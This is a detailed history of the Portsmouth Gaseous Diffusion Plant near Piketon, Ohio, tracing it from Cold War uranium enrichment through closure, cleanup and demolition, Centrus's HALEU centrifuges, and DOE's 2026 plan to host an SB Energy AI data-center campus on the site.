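# From uranium enrichment to AI campus at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant

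## The Piketon enrichment plant, 1952 to 2001

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant is a former uranium enrichment plant near the village of Piketon in Pike County, southern Ohio. It is named after the city of Portsmouth, about 25 miles to the south. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear program after the Second World War, built the plant between 1952 and 1956 to enrich uranium for weapons. The plant later also supplied the Navy and commercial power stations. It stopped enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion in 2001. Decommissioning began in 2011 and is still under way.

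On March 20, 2026, the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site, announced plans to use part of it for a 10-gigawatt campus of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. The developer is SB Energy, a company in the Japanese SoftBank group. The announcement came exactly seventy years after the news that the enrichment plant was in full operation. If built as planned, the campus will be the largest AI data center in the world, according to DOE's *Bradburne's Keynote Emphasizes Role of Planning in Portsmouth’s ‘Bright’ Future* (2026).

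Six jobs lie between the old plant and a working campus. Each has a test that an outsider can apply.

| Step | What would show it to be complete |
|---|---|
| Closing the plant | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion has stopped, and DOE no longer keeps the equipment ready for a restart |
| Demolishing it | All three main buildings are down, and their debris is in permanent disposal |
| Dealing with contamination | State and federal regulators accept that soil and groundwater meet the limits for the planned use |
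| Releasing the land | A deed passes ownership, or a signed lease grants use while the government stays the owner |
| Obtaining approvals | The developer holds the environmental decisions and permits it needs for the data centers and for their power supply |
| Settling with the county | Local bodies and the developer have signed terms for payments in place of property tax |

In practice the steps overlap, so a step can be complete on one parcel and barely begun on the next. The Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an April meeting at which Jud Lilly, DOE's acting lead at the site, described cleanup and private planning as running in parallel, with the company interested in moving in behind his crews as areas become available.

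### Enrichment in general terms

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors and all uranium bombs need a larger share of uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. In gaseous diffusion, a method the industry has since retired, operators turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it against porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 passed through slightly more often than the rest. Each pass raised the share very little, so the gas had to go through a long chain of barriers called a cascade, which is why the buildings were so large and used so much electricity.

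Low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuels power reactors. Highly enriched uranium (HEU), defined by convention as uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235, is used in weapons and naval reactors. Enrichment leaves behind depleted uranium hexafluoride (DUF6), which has lost most of its uranium-235. The plant's operators stored it in steel cylinders.

### Why the Commission chose Piketon

By 1951 the Commission was running short of enrichment capacity. The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear device in 1949, President Truman had ordered work on a thermonuclear weapon, and the country was at war in Korea. One gaseous diffusion plant was running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a second was under construction at Paducah, Kentucky. Planners wanted a third at least 150 miles from both, with enough capacity that any two could carry on if the other was disabled.

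The Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History* attributes the choice of site to flat land, plentiful electricity, a dependable source of water, local labor and suitable transport routes. The department's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017) gives a longer and more complicated account. By December 1951, the Commission's survey contractor, Stone & Webster, had narrowed a nationwide search to seven areas. Only the three in the Ohio River Valley had enough power to run the plant until its own power stations were ready. Louisville and Cincinnati were strong candidates, while the Portsmouth area was a weak third because its highways were poor and it was far from any large city.

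Louisville dropped out by March 1952, after business and civic groups protested against an "Atomic Plant" in their community. Cincinnati then led, and in April the Commission authorized further planning there. But by late July, a wage dispute with the skilled trades at the Commission's nearby Fernald uranium works had turned into work stoppages. Strikes and a shortage of housing had already delayed construction at Paducah, and the Commission wanted to avoid the same delays. Unions around Portsmouth were eager for the jobs and offered the Commission favorable terms. Businesses, elected officials and churches wrote letters in support of the "A-Plant". On August 12, 1952, the Commission announced that it had chosen Pike County.

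The longer account is more convincing. Power and water put the Ohio Valley on the shortlist but gave Piketon no advantage over its rivals, and transport was a disadvantage. Piketon was chosen for its peaceful labor relations and local support.

On the day of the announcement, government lawyers filed condemnation proceedings against every affected tract to keep speculators from driving up the price. The first boundary enclosed about 6,450 acres and about 50 farms. Planners soon cut the area to roughly 4,000 acres and let the rest return to private owners. The federal site today covers 3,777 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Conveyance of Real Property at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2017).

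### Building the plant

Peter Kiewit Sons', a construction company from Omaha, broke ground on November 18, 1952. The Commission hired the Goodyear tire company to operate the plant, and Goodyear set up a subsidiary, Goodyear Atomic Corporation, to do so. The builders handed over each section as they finished it, so one part of a building could be enriching uranium while crews were still working in another. *Goodyear Atomic Takes Over Operations*, part of the PORTS Virtual Museum's online history of the plant, records that Goodyear started the first production unit in September 1954. The whole plant was running in 1956, so some accounts date its start to 1954 and others to 1956. It was completed about six months early and cost $750 million, against an estimate of $1.2 billion.

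Three process buildings, X-326, X-330 and X-333, housed the cascade, each covering more than 30 acres. Their construction was ordinary, with concrete floors, steel frames and corrugated siding. The frames of the main buildings took about 100,000 tons of structural steel. The plant had its own fire department, police force, hospital, water works and sewage plant. The process buildings and most of the supporting structures sit inside Perimeter Road, a ring road that encloses about 1,200 acres. More than 2,500 acres of federal land lie outside it, much of it open field and forest, along with landfills, ponds and cylinder yards. DOE has long expected to release land outside the road sooner than land inside, where most of the demolition takes place.

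Officials now use the size of the plant's construction workforce as a yardstick for the campus. Greg Simonton, DOE's coordinator for the local advisory board, told its April 2026 meeting that there were "about 22,000 workers here in 1954" and that projections for the new project ran up to 50 percent higher. The histories support his figure for 1954. The Department of Energy gives a peak of as many as 22,500 workers that year, and an archived copy of its *Portsmouth Background* puts the number at nearly 23,000. A table of hires from 1954 gives a slightly lower figure of 21,172, since 21,201 of the 42,373 people hired by then had already left.

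These figures all describe construction at or near its peak. Goodyear had a staff of 1,800 in the summer of 1954 and expected to need about 4,000 to run the finished plant, less than a fifth of the peak construction workforce. By August 1956, only a handful of the construction workers were left.

Most of the builders also came from somewhere else. A labor survey at the start of the project found that the region had lost population between 1940 and 1950 and had about 18,500 potential workers within commuting distance, 900 of them in Pike County. Few of the 18,500 had a skilled building trade. In the 1954 table, people who had moved to the area made up 13,973 of the 21,172 workers, or two in three. These newcomers filled 3,681 of the 3,756 jobs for pipe fitters and plumbers, but only 250 of the 2,497 jobs for laborers.

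Housing lagged behind the arrival of workers. The Commission had planned for half the workforce to come from outside the area. Federal agencies put up 400 prefabricated houses and hundreds of rental trailers at Waverly and Piketon, but these were not all finished and occupied until the end of August 1954, after construction employment had peaked in May. Privately owned trailers, an estimated 3,700 of them across four counties, made up much of the shortfall. By August 1955 demand had collapsed. The new permanent housing projects had 650 empty units, 400 of them in Waverly, and developers were cutting rents to attract tenants.

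The public works lasted longer. US Highway 23 went from two lanes to four. The federal government approved $2.7 million for permanent schools and paid nearly $1 million toward sewers in Waverly and Piketon. The towns borrowed for much of the rest. Waverly's voters approved a $600,000 bond issue, most of it for water, and the village of Piketon issued $230,000 in bonds for its own water system.

### Power and water

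No utility in the region could have supplied the plant for long from its existing stations, so a group of them formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation. The company dates its founding to October 1, 1952, seven weeks after the choice of Piketon, and its first 25-year contract with the Commission to October 15. It built two coal-fired power stations, the 1,086-megawatt Kyger Creek at Cheshire, Ohio, and the 1,304-megawatt Clifty Creek at Madison, Indiana. Both began operating in 1955. According to the company's description of Kyger Creek, they were the largest power plants that private industry had built up to that time.

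The electricity reached the plant through two switchyards, which together could provide up to 2,200 megawatts. The PORTS Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard* compares this with the power needed to light New York City in the 1950s. Because the figure is the switchyards' capacity, it is best read as an upper limit on the plant's demand. The campus's planned 10 gigawatts is more than four times as much.

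SB Energy cannot simply take over that supply, because DOE cancelled the power contract. It gave notice in September 2000, and the contract ended on April 30, 2003. Since then, all the output of both stations has been available to the utilities that sponsor the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, under an agreement that runs to 2040. The site is still connected to the national grid, and local promoters advertise this to new industry.

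The water system is also oversized, though the site owns more of what it needs for water. Nearly all the electricity the plant used became heat, and its cooling towers evaporated 20 million gallons of water a day. The original pumping station on the Scioto River could deliver 40 million gallons a day. In a 2026 presentation to the advisory board, the local redevelopment group said the site's well fields had about the same design capacity and that current use was less than 2 million gallons a day.

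### From weapons to reactor fuel

The plant's first product was HEU for weapons. Paducah produced LEU and shipped it to Piketon for further enrichment. According to the Department of Energy, only Oak Ridge and Piketon produced HEU by gaseous diffusion in the United States, and Piketon made more of it, at higher enrichment levels and over a longer period.

According to DOE, the plant shifted its emphasis toward fuel for commercial power stations in the 1960s, but it kept making HEU for the Navy's submarine reactors for decades. EECAP's *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a page for former nuclear workers, also lists research and test reactors as customers. Upgrades that began in 1973 raised production by 65 percent. The Energy Research and Development Administration replaced the Commission as the plant's owner in 1975, and DOE replaced that agency in 1977.

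In 1979, DOE also began building a successor plant on the same site that would use centrifuges, a newer enrichment technology. It stopped construction in 1985, when demand for enriched uranium had fallen and foreign competition had grown. The buildings remained, and the idea of enriching uranium in them persisted.

HEU production ended in 1991, and for its last ten years the plant made only LEU for power reactors. In July 1993 the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a new government company that was later privatized, leased the enrichment operations, while DOE kept the land and responsibility for cleaning it up. USEC ended gaseous diffusion at Piketon in May 2001. DOE's *Portsmouth Background* puts the site's current workforce at more than 2,200, a little over half the permanent staff that Goodyear planned for in 1954.

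### What production left behind

Some of the contamination came from cleaning the plant. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with almost everything it touches and forms solids that can clog equipment, so crews cleaned pipes in vats of chemicals and vacuumed the floors of the process buildings. They removed grease with trichloroethene (TCE), an industrial solvent that the Department of Energy (2022) lists among the legacies of the production years. TCE is now the main contaminant in four large plumes of polluted groundwater under the site.

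When the plant shut down, uranium deposits remained inside the process equipment, along with lubricating oils and Pyranol, an insulating oil that contained long-lived toxic chemicals called PCBs. DOE also handles asbestos waste there. Closed landfills and burial grounds cover about 101 acres.

Mined uranium contains almost no neptunium or plutonium, which are made in reactors. The accepted explanation is that they reached enrichment plants in recycled uranium. The government recovered uranium from used reactor fuel and sent some of it back for enrichment, with traces of both elements still in it. Their presence around Piketon is one of the main subjects of local dispute. Lee Blackburn, speaking from the audience at the April 2026 meeting, cited a federal health agency's finding of neptunium and plutonium above background levels at an air monitor across from a middle school.

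Blackburn, a critic of DOE, also told the board that operators had deliberately released more than ten tons of radioactive and toxic gases into the air while purging the system, in events he called "Midnight Rockets". The minutes record no reply from the department to this allegation. Any such release would have scattered contamination over the surrounding land, unlike the solvents, which are concentrated beneath the plant.

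DUF6 is mainly a storage problem. In 2017 DOE had more than 25,000 cylinders of it to process at Piketon, including some from Oak Ridge. A plant on the site converts the material into a more stable chemical form and has processed more than 50,000 metric tons so far, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

### Who is responsible now

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the land, and its Office of Environmental Management (EM) runs the cleanup. EM has its own reason to want tenants, because transferring land reduces the cost of maintaining the site. DOE's 2017 assessment of land transfers gave this saving as part of their purpose, alongside economic development. Because DOE also reviews whether a parcel is fit to release, outside checks on its findings are more important.

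Those checks come mainly from the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) and the US EPA. Their role dates from 1989, when DOE signed a consent decree with the state and an administrative order with the US EPA. The formal cleanup program began the same year.

The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a nonprofit, handles redevelopment by taking surplus land and property from DOE and looking for new uses for them. Local leaders founded it in 1995 to create jobs in Pike, Ross, Jackson and Scioto counties as work at the plant declined. By 2001, DOE had given SODI $10 million in grants, and its members then included representatives of DOE, the cleanup contractor and USEC, according to the Department of Energy's *Reindustrialization Program at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2001).

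Residents have a formal channel in the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board, which advises EM on cleanup and meets in public. The board has no vote on budgets, leases or permits, but DOE must respond formally to its recommendations. In April 2026, the board sent a recommendation asking for money to plan for the campus, including roads for an estimated 30,000 or more construction workers.

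## The end of gaseous diffusion and the enrichment that followed

The Piketon plant was the only American plant still making HEU when it stopped in 1991. After that it made only reactor fuel, in tandem with Paducah. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, Paducah raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 2.75 percent, and Piketon raised it further to the 4 or 5 percent that power reactors use. By 2000 there was too little work for two plants, and USEC, which ran both, chose to keep Paducah.

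### Why USEC closed a plant

When Congress created USEC in 1992, it ordered the corporation to draw up a plan for its own sale. Dan Schaefer, a Colorado Republican who chaired a House energy subcommittee, supported the sale in 1995, arguing that private owners would do the work better and at lower cost. Government Executive (2001) quoted him in a feature on what had gone wrong.

The government sold all of USEC to investors on July 28, 1998, for about $1.9 billion. The sale did not include the plants, which USEC continued to lease from DOE. By law, the United States remained liable for USEC's operations between July 1993 and the sale. Congress also held back part of the corporation's cash, about $373 million according to USEC, to build and run facilities for treating DUF6 at Piketon and Paducah.

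As part of the sale, USEC agreed with the Treasury to keep both plants open until January 2005. GAO's *USEC Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant "Cold Standby" Plan* (2001), a legal opinion from the audit office of Congress, describes the exceptions. USEC could close a plant early if its credit rating fell below investment grade, or if it reasonably expected that to happen within twelve months. Both major rating agencies downgraded USEC in February 2000, about a year and a half after the sale. On June 21, 2000, USEC announced that it would stop enriching uranium at Piketon in June 2001.

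The plants at Piketon and Paducah were short of work partly because USEC was also buying from Russia, which replaced enrichment they could have done. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of HEU from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, after Russia had diluted it to reactor grade. USEC handled the purchases, and by 2000 this material made up about half of its annual sales, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). USEC resold the enrichment for more, on average, than it paid. But its margin was shrinking, and in 1999 it considered giving up its role as buyer unless the government paid it $200 million. USEC also reported that commercial demand for its services had fallen 18 percent since the sale.

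According to USEC, both plants were running at 25 percent of capacity in June 2000. An NRC document gives the same figure and adds that some investment firms had been urging USEC to shut one of the plants.

### Piketon or Paducah

USEC (2000) put electricity near the top of its reasons for keeping Paducah open, since the plant had lower power prices and more freedom to vary how much it drew. The company also cited Paducah's record of reliable operation, and said it had considered the condition of both plants and the risk of late deliveries. Its announcement gave no figures comparing the two sites.

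Piketon's one clear technical advantage was that it finished the product, so USEC had to upgrade Paducah before it could do without Piketon. An August 2000 NRC notice shows both plants producing until June 2001 while that work went on.

Ted Strickland, the Democrat who represented the area in the House, responded to the announcement the same day. His speech and the letters he entered with it, published in the Congressional Record as *On USEC Decision to Close Portsmouth* (2000), contain most of the arguments against closure. Strickland argued that nuclear power supplied about 23 percent of the country's electricity and that closing a plant would leave that share dependent on foreign fuel. He wanted the government to buy USEC back and run both plants. Gary Gensler, an under secretary at the Treasury, urged USEC's board to explore every alternative before it voted. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson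 said that USEC had inherited a healthy business and that its managers had weakened it.

None of the three proposed closing Paducah instead, because they objected to losing either plant. Their concern about security of supply was reasonable, since one plant would now have to cover USEC's customers whenever Russian shipments stalled, and GAO counted five delays since 1995. Their case was weaker on cost, because two plants at a quarter of capacity were expensive for any owner. A government owner could have decided that the spare capacity was worth paying for. After the sale, a board answerable to shareholders made that decision, and it voted for closure despite written objections from two departments.

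Paducah continued enriching uranium for twelve years longer than Piketon, until USEC stopped enrichment there in May 2013 (Department of Energy, *Paducah GDP Shutdown and Deactivation*). Electricity had given Paducah an advantage over Piketon, but not over newer technology. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2013), a budget watchdog critical of USEC's subsidies, noted that Paducah used substantially more power than its competitors.

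About 1,900 people worked at Piketon when USEC decided in June 2000 to close the plant, according to EHS Today's *USEC To Close Ohio Uranium Plant*. That February, USEC had already announced up to 850 layoffs across Piketon and Paducah (EHS Today, *DOE Releases Plan To Ease Layoffs at Piketon and Paducah Plants*, 2000). USEC later said the closure itself eliminated about 526 jobs, a little over a quarter of the June 2000 workforce, according to NucNet, a nuclear industry news agency. The loss was limited partly because DOE had decided to pay to keep much of the plant staffed.

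The Department of Energy's May 2001 assessment also forecast that industry moving onto the site would create about 2,600 direct jobs over ten years, depending on how well the land was marketed. It expected these jobs to make up for only part of the losses.

### Ten years of looking after a stopped plant

In October 2000, DOE announced that it would hold part of the plant in "cold standby" for five years. The equipment would not run, but operators and maintenance crews would keep it fit to restart if the country's supply of enriched uranium was seriously disrupted. DOE put the cost of this and the plan's other measures at $630 million.

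DOE planned to draw on $725 million left over from USEC's time as a government corporation because it considered standby an expense of privatization. GAO rejected this in January 2001, reasoning that privatization took place on a specific date and that the law did not cover costs that arose years later. Government Executive's *GAO says DOE misused funds to keep privatized plant open* (2001) reported that, according to a department spokesman, DOE was still committed to funding operations at the plant. The standby program went ahead.

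Restarting the plant would have been harder than the standby plan suggested. DOE had cancelled the plant's power contract a month before it announced the plan, and the supply ended at least two years before the plan's five years were up. After that, DOE would have needed a new source of electricity to restart the whole cascade.

DOE eventually gave up the option to restart the plant and moved it to cold shutdown, in which crews prepare equipment for decommissioning. This completed the first of the six steps. USEC had planned to hand the plant back in June 2002 and to keep its transfer and shipping work at Piketon for four or five years after enrichment ended. It instead moved the shipping work to Paducah after about one year, according to the NRC, but stayed on as DOE's caretaker for ten years. It returned buildings when it no longer needed them, and D&D began in 2011.

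A stopped plant still needs guards, firefighters, utilities and people to monitor the uranium left in the pipes. Spread evenly, the standby plan came to $126 million a year, although that includes the other measures. Dismantling is paid for separately, through a cleanup fund Congress set up in 1992. When GAO reviewed the fund in 2004, three years after Piketon closed, it recommended that Congress consider extending it by three years and then check whether the money would be enough. It also recommended that DOE work out the most likely time frames for cleaning up Piketon and Paducah.

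Closing the plant did not free any land for reuse. USEC's operations took up about 640 acres, and switching off the cascade left the contaminated buildings standing. Before anyone else could use that land, DOE would have to demolish the buildings, deal with the soil and sign a lease or a deed. Land away from the process buildings could be leased before the closure. In 1998, while the plant was still enriching uranium, DOE leased six to eight acres at the northern edge for a rail spur.

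### The replacement that USEC promised

When the government sold USEC, the understanding was that the company would develop a successor to gaseous diffusion. USEC's first candidate was a laser process called AVLIS. USEC spent several hundred million dollars of public money on AVLIS while it was a government corporation, according to Richardson, and then abandoned it. It next turned to gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning the gas at high speed and need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion.

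By the day of the closure announcement, USEC already had a list of requests for federal help. Richardson set them out in a letter to its chief executive:

- $50 million for developing the technology
- $1.2 billion in loan guarantees for building a plant
- use of the centrifuge buildings at Piketon that DOE had abandoned in 1985, which he estimated would save USEC $300 million and cost DOE $150 million
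- a joint research agreement with DOE

He complained that it came without a reasoned plan. At the time, the company ending enrichment at Piketon was also asking for public money to restart it.

In 2002 USEC announced that it had chosen the Portsmouth site for a project it named the American Centrifuge Plant. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the government had agreed to support USEC's operations at Paducah until the new plant was in commercial operation. The expected start date was repeatedly pushed back. DOE provided some of its help as uranium. In one deal, the department gave depleted uranium to a third party, which had USEC enrich it again. GAO found legal concerns with all four uranium transactions it examined and thought that DOE probably had no authority for this one, the largest. DOE disagreed, citing its powers under the Atomic Energy Act.

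USEC went bankrupt despite the support. Senator Markey's office, which had long criticized the subsidies, complained that DOE was still propping up a bankrupt company worth about $17 million. USEC emerged from bankruptcy in 2014 as Centrus Energy. By then, people in Pike County had seen two centrifuge projects, DOE's and USEC's, fall short of commercial production.

### Centrus and the return of enrichment

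The centrifuges now running at Piketon came from a much smaller project. In 2019 DOE hired Centrus to build a cascade of 16 machines and show that it could make HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. Many advanced reactor designs need this fuel, and the United States had no commercial source of it. The cascade began operating in 2023.

"Former enrichment site" fits the diffusion plant but not the whole reservation. PORTSfuture's newsletter *Updates on PORTS site redevelopment* (September 2025) listed Centrus's enrichment among the industries operating there, alongside the DUF6 conversion plant.

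HALEU production is still small. Centrus made about 900 kilograms a year under its DOE contract. It reported a total of more than 1,900 kilograms when it finished the contract in mid-June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). In *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials questioned whether the company had made another 1,000 kilograms since June 2025. Centrus says it completed a final batch of 900 kilograms, which would account for most of the difference. These weights are for uranium hexafluoride, which is only about two-thirds uranium. Forster (2026), in *An agreement to purchase enriched uranium for nuclear reactors could fuel long-term*, reported that the government had little use for the material and was storing much of it on site.

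Centrus now plans a plant more than ten times as productive, with a large LEU business beside it.

| | Late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| HALEU output | About 900 kilograms a year under the DOE contract | 12 metric tons a year in the initial build-out |
| LEU output | None on a commercial scale | Enough to meet existing sales commitments |
| Operating jobs | 150 when the expansion began | 300 more |
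| Construction jobs | Not reported | 1,000 |
| First new capacity | None yet | 2029 |

The job figures come from the company, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026). If they are accurate, about 450 people will run the enlarged plant, roughly a quarter of the diffusion plant's workforce in 2000. The 300 new operating jobs would be fewer than the 526 lost when diffusion ended.

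DOE is paying for part of the expansion through a $900 million order, which it awarded in January 2026 and Centrus signed in final form that summer. Options to buy HALEU could add $170 million. Customers are also contributing. The reactor developer X-energy agreed in August to prepay for some of its enrichment, according to Nuclear News' *Centrus, X-energy sign enrichment contract as TRISO-X expands TX-1 campus* (2026). Oklo, which plans reactors on neighboring land, had signed only a letter of intent by June.

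A change in trade policy has also helped. Russian uranium had taken work from Piketon in the 1990s, but Congress banned imports of Russian LEU from August 2024, subject to waivers (Centrus Energy, 2026). By November 2026 Centrus had $5.4 billion in enrichment sales commitments, up from $3 billion, according to Hupp's (2026) account of its third-quarter earnings call. Most of this was for LEU, the fuel that existing reactors burn. However, the commitments are contingent, and the company's present business is modest. It took in $55.5 million in the third quarter and lost $10.2 million, excluding a one-time accounting gain.

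The expansion has reached manufacturing and detailed design. The first new centrifuge left Centrus's factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2026, and the company has finished the first package of drawings certified for construction at Piketon. Until the new machines arrive, Centrus is using the original 16 centrifuges to make HALEU for commercial customers. DOE has allowed this while they work on a longer arrangement. In July, Centrus still expected a long-term extension of its lease on the plant.

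## Demolishing the plant and disposing of its waste

While Centrus prepares to add centrifuges, the Department of Energy (DOE) is still demolishing the old diffusion plant. The work covers about 415 structures, including switchyards, cooling towers, laboratories and offices, according to DOE's *Portsmouth D&D Program*. By late 2026, fifteen years after the work began, crews had demolished one of the three process buildings, were demolishing the second and were still clearing out the third.

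### The rules and the contractors

Ohio EPA oversees the demolition through orders called the Director's Final Findings and Orders, which follow the procedure of CERCLA, the federal Superfund law. DOE studies the alternatives, takes public comments and then commits to one in a record of decision.

DOE started with smaller buildings, under a 2012 memorandum covering 46 support structures. Two records of decision followed in 2015, after years of public meetings and a comment period that DOE extended to four months. The June decision settled where the waste would go, and the July decision covered demolishing the process buildings. Polluted soil and groundwater fall under the older consent decree with the state. Ohio EPA issued its final decision on the remaining areas in July 2023, according to DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026), which supports its budget request.

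The contractor Fluor-BWXT Portsmouth has done most of the work so far. The Southern Ohio Cleanup Company, or SOCCo, took over on October 1, 2025, under a ten-year contract worth up to $5.87 billion. *Who Is the Southern Ohio Cleanup Company?* (Salley, 2026) showed from federal records that, despite its name, SOCCo is a Delaware company that was based in South Carolina when it won the contract. SOCCo's owners are two large American contractors, Amentum and Fluor, and the US arm of Britain's Cavendish Nuclear.

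The handover to SOCCo kept some of the same ownership and management. Fluor, a partner in the previous contractor, Fluor-BWXT, holds 45.5 percent of SOCCo, and Greg Wilkett, who directed the site for Fluor-BWXT, is now SOCCo's program manager. This continuity has some practical value because crews are using what they learned on X-326 to take down X-333.

### Emptying a building

Before demolition, crews have to empty the building, a stage that the Department of Energy (DOE) calls deactivation. According to DOE, crews survey the building and its equipment, disconnect the machinery, remove asbestos and other hazardous material, and cut off the utilities.

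Deactivating X-326 took from 2011 to 2020. The building held 2,340 enrichment stages, each with a compressor, a cooler and a converter, the vessel that contained the porous barriers. Crews removed the last of more than 7,000 components from the main equipment floor in March 2016, the Department of Energy reported. The rest of the deactivation took about four more years.

The equipment in X-333 was much heavier, with the largest converters weighing 33 tons each, compared with almost five tons in X-326. Cutting such equipment apart is also hazardous. When workers at the site first used plasma cutters to separate converters from compressors, their respirators were inadequate for the smoke, and managers had to bring in fans and a different air supply.

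The main question at the end of deactivation is how much uranium remains, because residue can escape as dust when machines tear a building open, and enough uranium-235 in one place can start a chain reaction. Crews made more than a million measurements of residual contamination in X-326. Beside X-333, they set up a station to measure pieces of equipment up to 20 feet long and made more than 1,750 measurements there, according to the Department of Energy. The second count covers only large components, so it is not comparable to the first. Crews also had to clear every auxiliary system that had carried process gas. They finished deactivating X-333 in 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth/Paducah Project Office Year in Review*.

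DOE's contractor makes these measurements. Ohio EPA provides a check by reviewing DOE's work plans for demolishing each building and handling the waste. Before X-326 was demolished, managers were still finalizing those plans and getting the agency's approval, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade news service that covers the nuclear cleanup.

### Taking a building down

X-333 is 1,456 feet long, 970 feet wide and 82 feet high, with 66 acres of floor space. Its outer walls consisted of nearly 15,000 panels of transite, a cement material containing asbestos. Crews sprayed each panel with a fixative to hold the fibers in place, detached it by hand from an aerial lift, and wrapped it for disposal. According to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Crews Remove 15,000 Panels From Facility, Advancing Demolition* (2026), the work began in April 2025 and took just over a year.

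Machines first cut into the building itself in November 2025, while workers were still removing panels. The following spring, crews brought in a modified excavator with a shear that can apply 3,300 tons of cutting force, according to the Department of Energy's *Demolition Giant Takes on Portsmouth’s X-333 Process Building* (2026). Operators cut the steel frame section by section from protected cabs. Other workers then break the debris into smaller pieces, inspect it and load it onto trucks.

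The demolition takes place in the open air. Crews spray water continuously to keep dust down, and air monitors stand around the building and along the site perimeter, according to the Department of Energy's *EM Priority* (2025). Workers also built a lined berm around X-333 to hold water, as shown in the Department of Energy's *As Portsmouth Begins X-333 Demolition, Site Underscores No. 1 Priority* (2025).

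Some critics think this is not enough. At the April 2026 meeting of the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board, Pat Marida said that DOE should have kept the earlier demolition under cover and that dust had escaped. She said Michael Ketterer, a scientist who has tested for contamination near the site, found much lower readings at the air monitors during a COVID shutdown. She got no reply because officials do not answer questions during the board's public comment period.

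The dates weaken her argument about demolition. DOE started tearing down X-326 in 2021, so a pause in 2020 would have interrupted equipment removal and other work, but not the demolition of that building. Lower readings during such a pause could still mean that dust was escaping before demolition began. To settle the point, someone would have to compare the monitor readings with a dated log of the work at each building.

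### What leaves the site and what stays

Some equipment and scrap is clean enough to use again. Under an agreement with DOE, SODI can reuse, sell or recycle it and spend the proceeds on local development. An archived DOE page puts the proceeds at more than $2 million and lists grants of $150,000 to each of the four surrounding counties. The advisory board wants DOE to recycle more metal, building on earlier work to recover nickel.

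DOE had to choose between shipping all the rest away and burying some of it at Piketon. In its 2015 waste decision, DOE chose to send the more contaminated debris to licensed facilities in other states and bury the less contaminated debris in the on-site disposal facility, a landfill built for the purpose.

Burying debris on the reservation means short truck trips instead of long hauls across several states. But the landfill will permanently rule out other uses for part of the reservation, and someone will have to monitor it long after demolition ends. DOE's summary of the decision does not give the total volume of waste or the cost of shipping all of it away, so readers cannot judge from it how much money the landfill saves.

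DOE defends the arrangement by saying that more than 99 percent of the radioactivity in the X-326 debris left Ohio. If that is right, most of what went into the landfill from X-326 was bulky but only slightly radioactive. The figure is less reassuring about the landfill as a whole, because it measures only radioactivity and covers only one building. The landfill also takes other hazardous material, such as the asbestos panels from X-333. And while DOE shipped the 7,000 components from X-326 to other sites, it has put at least some of the waste from emptying X-333 into the landfill and is doing the same with X-330. A comparable figure for those two buildings would show how much of their radioactivity stays in Ohio.

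Under its own rules for radioactive waste, DOE could not place any waste in the landfill until it had signed a disposal authorization, which it did, conditionally, in December 2019. Crews put in the first waste in 2021. The landfill is divided into cells. Each cell has a liner underneath and will eventually have a cover on top. Water that seeps through the waste, called leachate, drains to a treatment system. DOE's contractor samples the leachate and the nearby groundwater, surface water and air, and measures radiation around the facility.

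Ohio EPA also inspects how DOE handles waste across the site. In 2024 it inspected the site four times and issued two notices of violation, one for missing labels on drums and the other for too much suspended solid material in discharged water. DOE says it has dealt with both. Its contractor told the advisory board that about two findings a year is normal.

Some residents object to the work continuing while their questions about illness remain unanswered. Gina Doyle, of the group Don't Dump on Us, told the board that demolition and waste handling were continuing "as if this community has no unresolved concerns." She asked for an independent health study. DOE says its monitoring shows a public radiation dose far below the federal limit.

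### How the planned use shaped the cleanup

In 2010, DOE paid Ohio University to find out what people in the region wanted the site to become. Of 998 people surveyed, 83 percent named jobs, the economy or business development as the most important local issue. The university then worked with residents to draw up possible future uses and put them to a vote. Uses that would create jobs received 95 percent of the votes.

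According to the Department of Energy, the public's first choice for the site was a nuclear facility, followed by green energy production, industry or manufacturing, and national research and development. Data centers were not among these four. The vote is good evidence that people wanted an employer on the site, but little evidence of whether they would have chosen an AI campus, and it did not cover burying waste there.

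The university's program, PORTSfuture, still exists. *Combined Activities Report* (Howe, 2025) describes it as an independent broker of data and information. However, DOE pays for the program, whose tasks include attracting private developers, so its more recent work is better read as support for redevelopment than as a neutral test of opinion.

DOE's Greg Simonton told the advisory board's April 2026 meeting that the strong support for redevelopment expressed in the consultation had guided cleanup planning from about 2012. Local leaders also asked for a phased approach, in which companies could move in while D&D continued elsewhere.

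Demolition debris does not pack tightly, so the landfill needs large amounts of soil around the debris. DOE agreed with local representatives to dig up contaminated soil inside Perimeter Road for this purpose rather than bring in clean soil, as SODI's Kevin Shoemaker explained at the same meeting. Otherwise, the old landfills and polluted ground in the middle of the plant would have remained as scattered patches where nobody could build. Once crews have removed them, DOE expects to have about 1,000 connected acres for industry.

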